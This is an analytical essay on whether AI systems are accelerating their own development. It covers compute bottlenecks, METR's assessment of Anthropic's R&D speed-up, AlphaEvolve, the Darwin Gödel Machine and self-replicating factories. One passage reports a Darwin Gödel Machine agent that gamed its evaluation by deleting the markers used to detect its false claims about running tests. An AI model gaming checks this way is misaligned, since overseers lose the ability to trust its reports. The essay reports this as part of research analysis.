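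The 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs the AI researchers. It leaves out the compute they would need for experiments and for training new models, as Tadepalli acknowledges. The model is also optimistic about tasks that haven't been automated. With 90 percent of tasks automated and unlimited AI labour, Amdahl's law limits research to 10 times the human rate. Tadepalli lets extra work on one task partly make up for too little work on another, which raises the limit to about 370 times under the paper's calibration. Some substitution is possible in real research, since a good theoretical argument can occasionally save months of testing, but nobody knows whether as much is possible as the model assumes.

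### Research that runs short of compute

AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. Let K be the compute available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, human or artificial, and suppose research output is

2KL/(K + L)

When K and L are both 1, output is 1. If K stays at 1 because the company can't get more chips, raising labour to 3 gives an output of 1.5, raising it to 9 gives 1.8, and raising it to a million gives just under 2. However many AI researchers the company runs, and however good they are, output never more than doubles, because they have to wait for the same chips.

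This pessimistic result comes from the choice of formula. If output were K + L, labour could replace compute completely and there would be no ceiling. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The formula above has an elasticity of 0.5. There is always a ceiling of this kind when the elasticity is below 1, but not when it is above 1.

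Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity from the behaviour of four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper over this period, while salaries rose. If a company can easily replace staff with compute, it should respond by buying far more compute per employee.

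The companies did buy far more compute per employee, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute came out at 2.58. On that estimate, the two are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips wouldn't stop an explosion. But Whitfill and Wu noted that models kept getting larger, so a realistic experiment needed more compute each year. They repeated the analysis, measuring compute by how many experiments it could run at close to the scale of the best models. Chips had become cheaper, but these experiments had become more expensive, and the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, labour and compute are like left and right shoes, and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

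The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu didn't choose between them. Some statistical evidence counts against the higher estimate. If the simple model was right, adding the size of the companies' training runs to the calculation should have made no difference, but it made an enormous one. In one of their checks, Whitfill and Wu also changed how they priced compute, and the higher estimate fell to 0.89, below the threshold.

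The lower estimate rests on worse data, though. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they admit that it could make the estimate badly wrong. The analysis is a good first attempt, but its 27 data points, one per company per year, are too few to answer the question.

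Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, software can improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips only if new ideas get easier to find as the field advances. In that case, a constant team of human researchers would have been enough to set off an explosion without AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

The middle case, an elasticity of exactly 1, still slows the loop, but less drastically. If compute accounts for two thirds of research output and labour for one third, doubling the AI labour raises research effort by only 26 percent. For the loop to speed up, r would have to be above 3 instead of above 1. An automatic summary on the Effective Altruism Forum of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, reports a calculation of this type, in which compute bottlenecks cut the effective returns about threefold,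 to below 1.

Eth and Davidson gave several replies to the worry about compute. As algorithms improve, experiments need less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Researchers can also extrapolate from small experiments to large ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. A huge staff of AI researchers could also plan each experiment more carefully, catch bugs before it starts, and stop it as soon as the result is clear.

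Eth and Davidson took a similar view of training time. Training a leading model can take months, and if every successor needs months of training, progress can't get faster than that. But a company could use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, for example, the company could cut a two-month run to about three weeks and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model. They concluded that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. These are all reasonable ideas about what a clever workforce might do, and there is evidence for the argument about small experiments. But OpenAI's success with GPT-4 was in predicting how a known design behaves at a larger scale. It's less clear that small experiments would reveal which new designs work only at a large scale.

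### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines the present, whereas the estimates discussed so far concern a future in which AI systems do most or all of the research. The nine economists avoid the disputed term "recursive self-improvement" and look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would keep getting faster even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips.

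A basic model of recursive self-improvement is a loop with three links. Research effort produces more efficient algorithms, more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI systems, and more capable AI systems add to research effort. The strength of each link is the percentage change in its output for a 1 percent change in its input. The strength of the loop is the product of these three strengths. The acceleration sustains itself if that product is greater than 1, so one weak link can prevent this even if the other two are strong.

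Cunningham and colleagues based the link from research to algorithms on an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Staff numbers and computing capacity have also roughly tripled each year, so the returns to research are about 1. They based the link from algorithms to capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Each one-point gain on the index has historically required about 15 percent more training compute, and they assumed that a 15 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency would have the same effect.

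They had almost no direct evidence for the remaining link, from capability back to research effort, so they worked out how strong it would have to be. If gaining one more point on the index takes about 15 percent more research effort, that point must make the company's research at least 15 percent more productive to supply the effort needed for the next one. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from the older model to the newer one would have to raise Anthropic's research output by 15 percent.

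The real figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence that AI made engineers any faster was inconclusive. Since then, Anthropic's staff have said in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point, while 15 percent per point would have required more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and people's work is only part of what goes into research. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

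That conclusion is probably right, but the comparison of 9 with 15 supports it less strongly than it seems to. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the authors believe that the true figure has been rising. If, for illustration, Claude had doubled its users' productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent per point, but the gain over the last four would be 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold.

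The threshold could also change. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 2.5-fold per year for one stage of training the largest models to tenfold per year for the whole process. If everything else stays the same, the slower rate raises the threshold to about 18 percent and the faster rate lowers it to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent they calculated. But research inputs have probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Still, the rate of algorithmic progress also determined the results of most of Tadepalli's simulations, and it's uncomfortable that choosing a different published estimate can reverse the answer.

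Crossing the threshold may also matter less than it sounds. AI systems may be good at improving some parts of the training process and poor at others. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast, so AI systems that specialise in this kind of work would make rapid progress and then run out of things to fix. An experiment at METR fits this pattern. AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. People working on the same problem hit diminishing returns much more slowly.

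Some algorithms may also be useful only to companies that keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that recent discoveries have helped large training runs much more than small ones. If this is due to the nature of algorithms, a brilliant AI researcher with a fixed stock of chips would soon have many designs that are too big to use. It could also be because researchers have had little reason to look for designs that suit small runs while computing budgets were growing every year. We can't yet tell from the data which explanation is right.

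Recursive self-improvement could also speed up only in some areas, producing AI systems that keep getting better at writing training code and proving theorems but not much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than general acceleration, because a program can check whether training code runs faster but can't easily check whether a business plan is wise.

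However, their main calculation leaves out money. More capable AI systems earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help produce even more capable systems. This loop is slower than the software loop but adds to it, so a company's progress might still accelerate even if its software loop is too weak to sustain itself. Even without acceleration, AI systems will keep improving as long as companies keep adding researchers and chips.

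Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper with others, work at METR. In a note for METR (2026) accompanying an earlier version of the paper, they called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They had reviewed the possible bottlenecks in data, compute and experiments, and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them.

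Better data would narrow this down quickly. The paper asks AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI systems. Ideally, a company would randomly assign extra staff to some teams and extra compute to others, then compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, the paper suggests a cheaper alternative, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

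## How far AI systems now build their successors

Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much AI systems already contribute to AI research. They now do most of the work in some of the jobs involved in making a frontier model and little in others, so an overall figure is hard to interpret without knowing which jobs it covers.

### Who does which job

The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By that account, people still choose most of the research questions. To test how well its models could do this, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour. Each model saw only the work before the detour and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher chose the better next step. Anthropic's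 best model won 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

Those numbers make Claude look better than it is, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers went wrong. When it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was good, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's only about 20 percent of the time. Claude may be a useful second opinion for a researcher who is stuck, but a laboratory that always followed its suggestions would discard many good decisions.

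Writing code has changed the most. Engineers describe what they want, Claude writes and runs the code, and the engineers check the result. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although Claude again judged success. Checking is now the slow part because engineers can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, so Anthropic also has Claude review proposed changes. The company found that this automatic review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

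AI systems also run experiments well once somebody has decided what counts as success. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had given a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and that the agents designed every experiment themselves. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and roughly $18,000 of compute.

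The agents worked ten times as many hours as the two researchers, if the researchers worked 40-hour weeks. But a company probably cares more about money and calendar time than about hours worked, and the agents did well on both. The bigger problem is that their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and a method that works only in a small experiment doesn't help anyone build a successor. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rule.

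There is less public evidence about AI's role in preparing training data. Even the sceptical Pickering accepts that AI systems write practice problems, produce sample answers and filter out the bad ones. They can also write the programs that check answers during reinforcement learning. People still decide which abilities and habits the training should reward. A mistake in that decision can be harder to notice than a bug in the code, because a bug often crashes the program, while a badly chosen reward produces a working model with the wrong habits.

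In training, people settle the design and decide when to commit scarce chips to a long run, while AI systems help keep the run going. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the cause. The work took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

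Anthropic tests every new model by asking it to speed up the same code, which trains a small AI model. Claude has made this code 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it shouldn't count as a real-world training speed-up. The exercise is useful mainly for comparing one Claude model with the next.

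AI systems also help test new models by writing test questions and grading the answers, while people interpret the results and decide what to release. Claude graded work by Claude models in two of Anthropic's measurements above. This is convenient because people couldn't read thousands of sessions, but a model may overlook mistakes that it would have made itself.

### Two loops that ran in 2025

In two experiments from 2025, AI systems improved software without a person approving each change. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, a Google DeepMind system of the same name. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. Google's Gemini language models then propose changes, the scoring program tests each new version, and the good ones go into a database. Later requests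 to Gemini include some of these versions, so new proposals can build on them.

Google used AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, to improve code that multiplies matrices (large tables of numbers) during Gemini's training. The new version ran 23 percent faster on average. This was a real loop, because Gemini helped speed up its own training, but it cut total training time by only 1 percent. On those figures, the code took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5 percent. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity. That is worth a lot of money at Google's size, but the company can recover the same idle capacity only once.

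Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and wrote that each cycle of improvement took months. AlphaEvolve also needs a program that can score every candidate. A computer can quickly measure whether code runs faster, but a company might have to spend months training each candidate to find out whether a new design makes a better frontier model. Most of the important choices in AI research are closer to choosing a model design than to speeding up code.

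The other system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrote its own program. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody knows how to find such proofs for ordinary software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used tests instead.

The system started with a simple coding agent, a language model with a Python program that let it edit files and run commands. In each round, the system picked an agent from its collection, used the record of a failed task to suggest an improvement, and had the agent make that change to its own Python program. The new agent then attempted a set of programming problems. The system kept every agent that could still edit code, including poor ones, because a poor agent sometimes had excellent descendants.

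After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems that the researchers used from SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults, up from 20 percent for the original agent. On a second test, the score rose from 14 to 31 percent. The useful changes were ones a good engineer might have made, such as adding better tools for editing files and generating several solutions before choosing one.

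The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment was limited because its language model never changed. The agents improved only the tools around the model, and the best of them roughly matched the best open-source agents designed by people. Anthropic writes that newer models had reached the top of SWE-bench by 2026. Companies achieved this by training better models, which the Darwin Gödel Machine did not do.

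One agent also cheated when the researchers asked the system to reduce false claims about using tools, such as saying it had run a test when it hadn't. The agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect these claims. The researchers caught it because they had a record of every change, but people can read less of that record as a loop gets larger.

### What the companies' own figures measure

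In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90 percent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

When Claude writes 80 percent of the code, the speed-up for engineers can be far less than fivefold. Suppose a 100-hour project includes 30 hours of writing code, with the rest spent on planning, waiting for experiments and checking. If Claude writes 80 percent of the code instantly, it saves 24 hours. If the engineer then spends 8 hours checking that code, the project takes 84 hours, a speed-up of only 1.19 times.

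AI-written code may not speed up the work at all. An engineer could write the same 1,000 lines as before and have Claude add 4,000 lines of optional tests. Claude would then have written 80 percent of the code, but the engineer would finish no sooner. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* says that nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a gain in speed, though some versions of the measure are worth tracking. Shibu (2025) reported in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* that in Anthropic's August 2025 survey, its engineers thought they could fully delegate at most 20 percent of their work, mostly the tedious parts.

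Counting output has similar problems. The typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. No company would have spent that much of an engineer's time on it, so the fixes were useful but didn't save Anthropic four years of work.

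The other common measure is to ask staff how much AI helps them. The fourfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues used came from a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026. By October, people using the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. METR considers these later answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought in informal Slack polls, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even if staff do work 12 times faster, the company as a whole speeds up by less if their work then has to wait for chips.

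In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey and concluded that its results provided little evidence about the overall risk. An experiment also suggests that people are bad at judging how much AI tools speed up their work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly chose the tasks on which programmers were allowed to use AI tools. The programmers took 19 percent longer with the tools, but afterwards believed that the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. AI systems have since improved so much that the slowdown is out of date, but people's ability to estimate their own speed probably hasn't improved as much.

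In September 2026, Anthropic published an index meant to cover all of its AI research and development, not just code. According to the index, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans still supervise the work Claude leads. The index is a better measure than counting lines of code, but Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, and outsiders can't tell how loose the standard for "led" was.

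*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from this rise that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the work Claude already leads. But a sensible company hands over the easiest work first, so the last part could take much longer.

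The same month, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities. Even on tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successful attempts needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

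Both companies profit from appearing close to building machines that do research, because investors pay for growth. Anthropic was preparing in November 2026 for what could be the largest stock market launch ever, KSL reports. But a company that has promised to take expensive precautions once AI speeds up its research by a certain amount also has a reason to report a speed-up just below that amount. It's therefore hard to say whether the companies' interests would push their figures up or down.

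### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has made a promise of this kind. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the threshold is the point at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it didn't believe its models had reached this point, and it invited METR to examine the claim.

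METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

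For its main measurement, METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index against time. The slope after October 2025 was 1.9 times as steep as the slope before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

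Much of the case that the pace of AI development has changed depends on models the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October 2026, The Indian Express reports. As thezvi notes, without them one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed. That argument is now hard to maintain. Anyone relying on released models would have seen the change months late, if at all, which is a good reason to want outside inspectors inside the companies.

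When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, so their scores are a poorer guide to ability. The first explanation would considerably weaken the main result, and the published evidence doesn't rule it out.

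METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't begun to increase its training compute at a faster rate, which could have explained the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it in late 2025, but 80,000 Hours writes that these can't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though it called this judgement substantially uncertain.

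Faster progress isn't by itself evidence of recursive self-improvement, because new methods can raise the pace without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted results that weren't used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models were already available during the earlier part of METR's comparison, so they are unlikely to explain the whole change after October 2025.

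If progress has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, slightly below Anthropic's threshold of two. The same calculation gives 1.24 with METR's low figure of 1.3, and 2.6 with its high figure of 3. METR's estimates are thus compatible with a company being well short of the threshold or far past it.

Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. This wording was defensible, but it left out how close the company's estimate was to two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated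 an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and read the assessment, went further, writing in a comment quoted by thezvi that the threshold seems to have been crossed already.

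### What readers cannot check

Outsiders can't settle the question themselves, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed this evidence. The deleted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks, which are the numbers required for the growth equations. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed what it had seen but couldn't describe.

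Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the deletions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the deletions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the deleted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are probably sincere, and the second is serious because publishing ways to speed up AI research would undermine efforts to reduce the risk from it. But it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from everyone outside Anthropic and METR, since a government inspector bound to secrecy could read it without revealing anything to competitors.

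Readers therefore have to trust METR, which was fairly open about its own difficulties. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the deletions. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion, so nobody outside the company knows how the compute is divided.

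Even the deleted evidence might not settle the argument. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

### Reasons to expect less

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document on tests and risks released with the model in September 2026) found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. This finding is fairly close to METR's, although the two seem to contradict each other. According to thezvi, the card estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5, and the card for another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, estimated about 1.7. METR reached 1.9 because it added scores from newer unreleased models. This small difference in measurement has a large effect on the headline finding only because Anthropic's threshold is two.

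A more important limitation is that all these numbers come from tasks that somebody can specify and mark. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR itself warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" work. The writer Ramez Naam made a similar argument two months earlier in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). He read the performance of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat, even as other measures rose. Naam wrote before METR's results came out, so he couldn't account for the unreleased Anthropic models, but his objection still applies to them because METR's main measurement provides little evidence about open-ended research.

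In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar outcome when they repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

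Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. But the result matches Anthropic's description of its models as excellent at carrying out a plan and much less reliable at deciding what is worth doing, and it is consistent with the test in which Claude's suggestions lost to good human decisions about 80 percent of the time.

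Anthropic replies that great ideas are rare in AI research anyway, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. Even if Claude's judgement never improves, each researcher can direct far more work than before. This is a strong argument that AI will keep speeding up research, but a weaker one that the pace will keep rising. If people must still choose the direction, their time eventually becomes the limit, as code review did when Claude began to write most of the code.

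METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, Infobae reports. It wasn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment as it learned more. For now, the speed-up comes mainly from people working with AI assistants rather than from AI systems working alone. But researchers at Anthropic told METR that they saw "signs of life" in autonomous work by AI on the most important parts of training.

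## Robots that build robots and programs that copy themselves

When Claude helps to build its successor, people supply the chips, the electricity and the buildings. A machine that reproduced on its own would have to make or obtain all of these. The danger also differs from that of self-improvement, because a population of machines can grow very fast even if the machines never improve. How fast it grows depends mainly on what the machines still need from people.

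### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) lists several common objections to self-reproducing machines. One is an old argument that no machine could copy itself, because it would need a full description of itself to work from. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, then a description of that, and so on without end.

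John von Neumann, who also proposed the complexity threshold, found a way round the problem in the late 1940s. His machine has four parts:

- a builder, which can make any machine if it has a description of that machine
- a copier, which duplicates a description without acting on it
- a controller, which runs the builder and the copier in the right order
- a stored description of the builder, the copier and the controller, but not of the description itself

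The controller first passes the description to the builder, which follows it as instructions to make a new builder, copier and controller. This new machine can't reproduce yet, because it has no description. So the controller passes the same description to the copier, which duplicates it as plain data, just as a photocopier can duplicate a recipe without being able to cook. Copying the description this way means it doesn't have to describe itself, which avoids the endless series. Finally, the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on.

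Living cells also use their DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann worked out this logic before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

The design also allows for inheritance. If an arm of the machine gets bent, its offspring will still have straight arms, because the builder works from the description. But if the description changes, the builder makes a different machine, the copier duplicates the change, and every later generation has it. Von Neumann left room in the description for extra equipment that plays no part in reproduction, so a change there could produce a more capable machine that still reproduces. He did little work on whether a line of machines would improve this way. In the version he worked out in most detail, nearly any random change would break the machine.

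He described the machine in two settings. In the first, a physical one, it floats in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part and checks whether the instructions call for it. If they do, it joins the part to the growing copy, and if not, it throws the part back. Because this was hard to treat mathematically, he moved the machine to an imaginary checkerboard, where each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. Researchers did not publish a complete working version until 1995, and it used slightly different rules. It needed about 63 billion steps to make one copy, or two years on a computer that managed 1,000 steps a second, so its creators published it without having seen it reproduce.

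Von Neumann showed that self-reproduction involves no contradiction, but his physical machine is supplied with ready-made parts. He knew that this could make the problem trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that inserts the one missing fuse into an otherwise complete robot. It has technically made a copy of itself, but a factory did nearly all the work. When someone claims that a robot has reproduced, it is therefore worth asking how much of the new robot already existed.

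### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study tried to design a machine that would reproduce itself starting from raw soil. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that the study's leaders had informally decided to avoid such a controversial subject. Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, visited and insisted that somebody examine it, so four participants formed their own team. Robert Freitas was one of the four, so the book's account is partly an insider's.

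Frosch was interested because of an earlier calculation. If NASA landed 100 tons of ordinary machinery on the Moon, it would need about 6,000 years to produce a million tons of solar cells. If the machinery could also build more machinery like itself, it would need less than 20 years.

The team's design begins with a 100-ton "seed" factory, roughly the cargo of four Apollo missions. Paving robots melt the lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a floor. Mining robots dig up soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which separates out the useful elements. Other machines turn these into parts and assemble them into new machines, all under a growing roof of solar cells. The seed takes a year to unpack, after which the factory makes 100 tons of its own components every year.

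That one-year replication time was an assumption, though people often cite it as a finding. The team chose 100 tons and one year as trial values, then estimated that such a factory would need between 63 and 146 tons of equipment and between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts of power. These ranges are compatible with the trial values but much too wide to confirm them, and the report called the numbers crude estimates.

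The growth figures also need care, because a modest difference in the assumed growth rate changes them greatly. If each factory builds its replicas alone, the number of factories doubles every year and reaches 512 by the tenth working year, with a combined output of 51,200 tons a year. The report's better-known figure of about a million tons a year assumes a faster schedule, in which all the factories work together on the next one and it starts helping as soon as it is finished. The number of factories then grows about 2.7-fold each year. By the eighteenth year, doubling gives 13 million tons a year, while the faster schedule gives 3.7 billion, which is nearly 300 times as much and close to the team's figure for humanity's entire industrial output. Nobody had built even one such factory, so the actual growth rate could not be measured.

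NASA never built one. Frosch left when the presidency changed hands in 1981, and the agency's new leaders chose not to fund the plan.

### Why closure decides the outcome

The hardest problem in the lunar design was closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-replicating system can supply without outside help. The NASA team also counted control. A factory that can make and power everything still can't reproduce on its own if people on Earth have to direct it. Similarly, many good machine shops have a dozen or so machine tools that can make nearly all the parts for another set, but people have to direct the cutting and assemble the parts.

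Earlier studies of space factories that were not meant to reproduce had concluded that the factories could supply 90 to 96 percent of their own needs. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts" because they were small but indispensable. They included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get every chemical element it needed. The NASA design used only 18 elements, so it would need 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of factory. A factory made from the mix of 84 elements that American industry used would need 2,984 kilograms, because some of those elements are very rare on the Moon. To copy itself once, a 100-ton factory would have to process 4,500 tons of soil in the first case and nearly 300,000 tons in the second.

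In both cases, the first 90 percent required little soil, at most 14 kilograms per kilogram of factory. Freitas and Zachary therefore thought it might make more sense to import the last 5 to 10 percent from Earth. Their calculation covers only raw materials, and a factory with enough silicon may still be unable to make computer chips.

Machines added to make the missing parts have parts of their own, which may also be missing. Suppose a factory can't make 1,000 kinds of part, and the equipment needed to make each kind adds an average of 0.5 new kinds to the list. The designers then have to add 500 more kinds, then 250, then 125, and the list ends at about 2,000. If the average is 0.9, the list ends at about 10,000, and if it is one or more, the list never ends. For industry as a whole the list evidently does end, since existing machines, with people's help, make all the machines there are.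 Freitas and Zachary wrote that the smallest self-sufficient "machine economy" was unknown.

An example shows how much the last few percent can matter. Suppose 1,000 robots can double their number every year. In one case, they make everything themselves. In the other, they need imported chips, and the supplier can provide enough for only 50,000 new robots a year.

| Year | Robots that make every part | Robots that need imported chips |
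|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 6 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| 7 | 128,000 | 114,000 |
| 8 | 256,000 | 164,000 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 264,000 |
| 15 | 32,768,000 | 514,000 |

The two populations are identical for six years, so an observer would have no reason to expect them to grow differently later. Then the chip supply limits the second population, which grows by 50,000 a year instead of doubling.

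Building faster hardly helps the robots that need imported chips. If both populations could double every six months, the robots that make every part would number about a billion after ten years, while those that need imported chips would number only 407,000 because chip deliveries would not have increased. A company could spend heavily on better robots and factories and gain almost nothing until someone made more chips.

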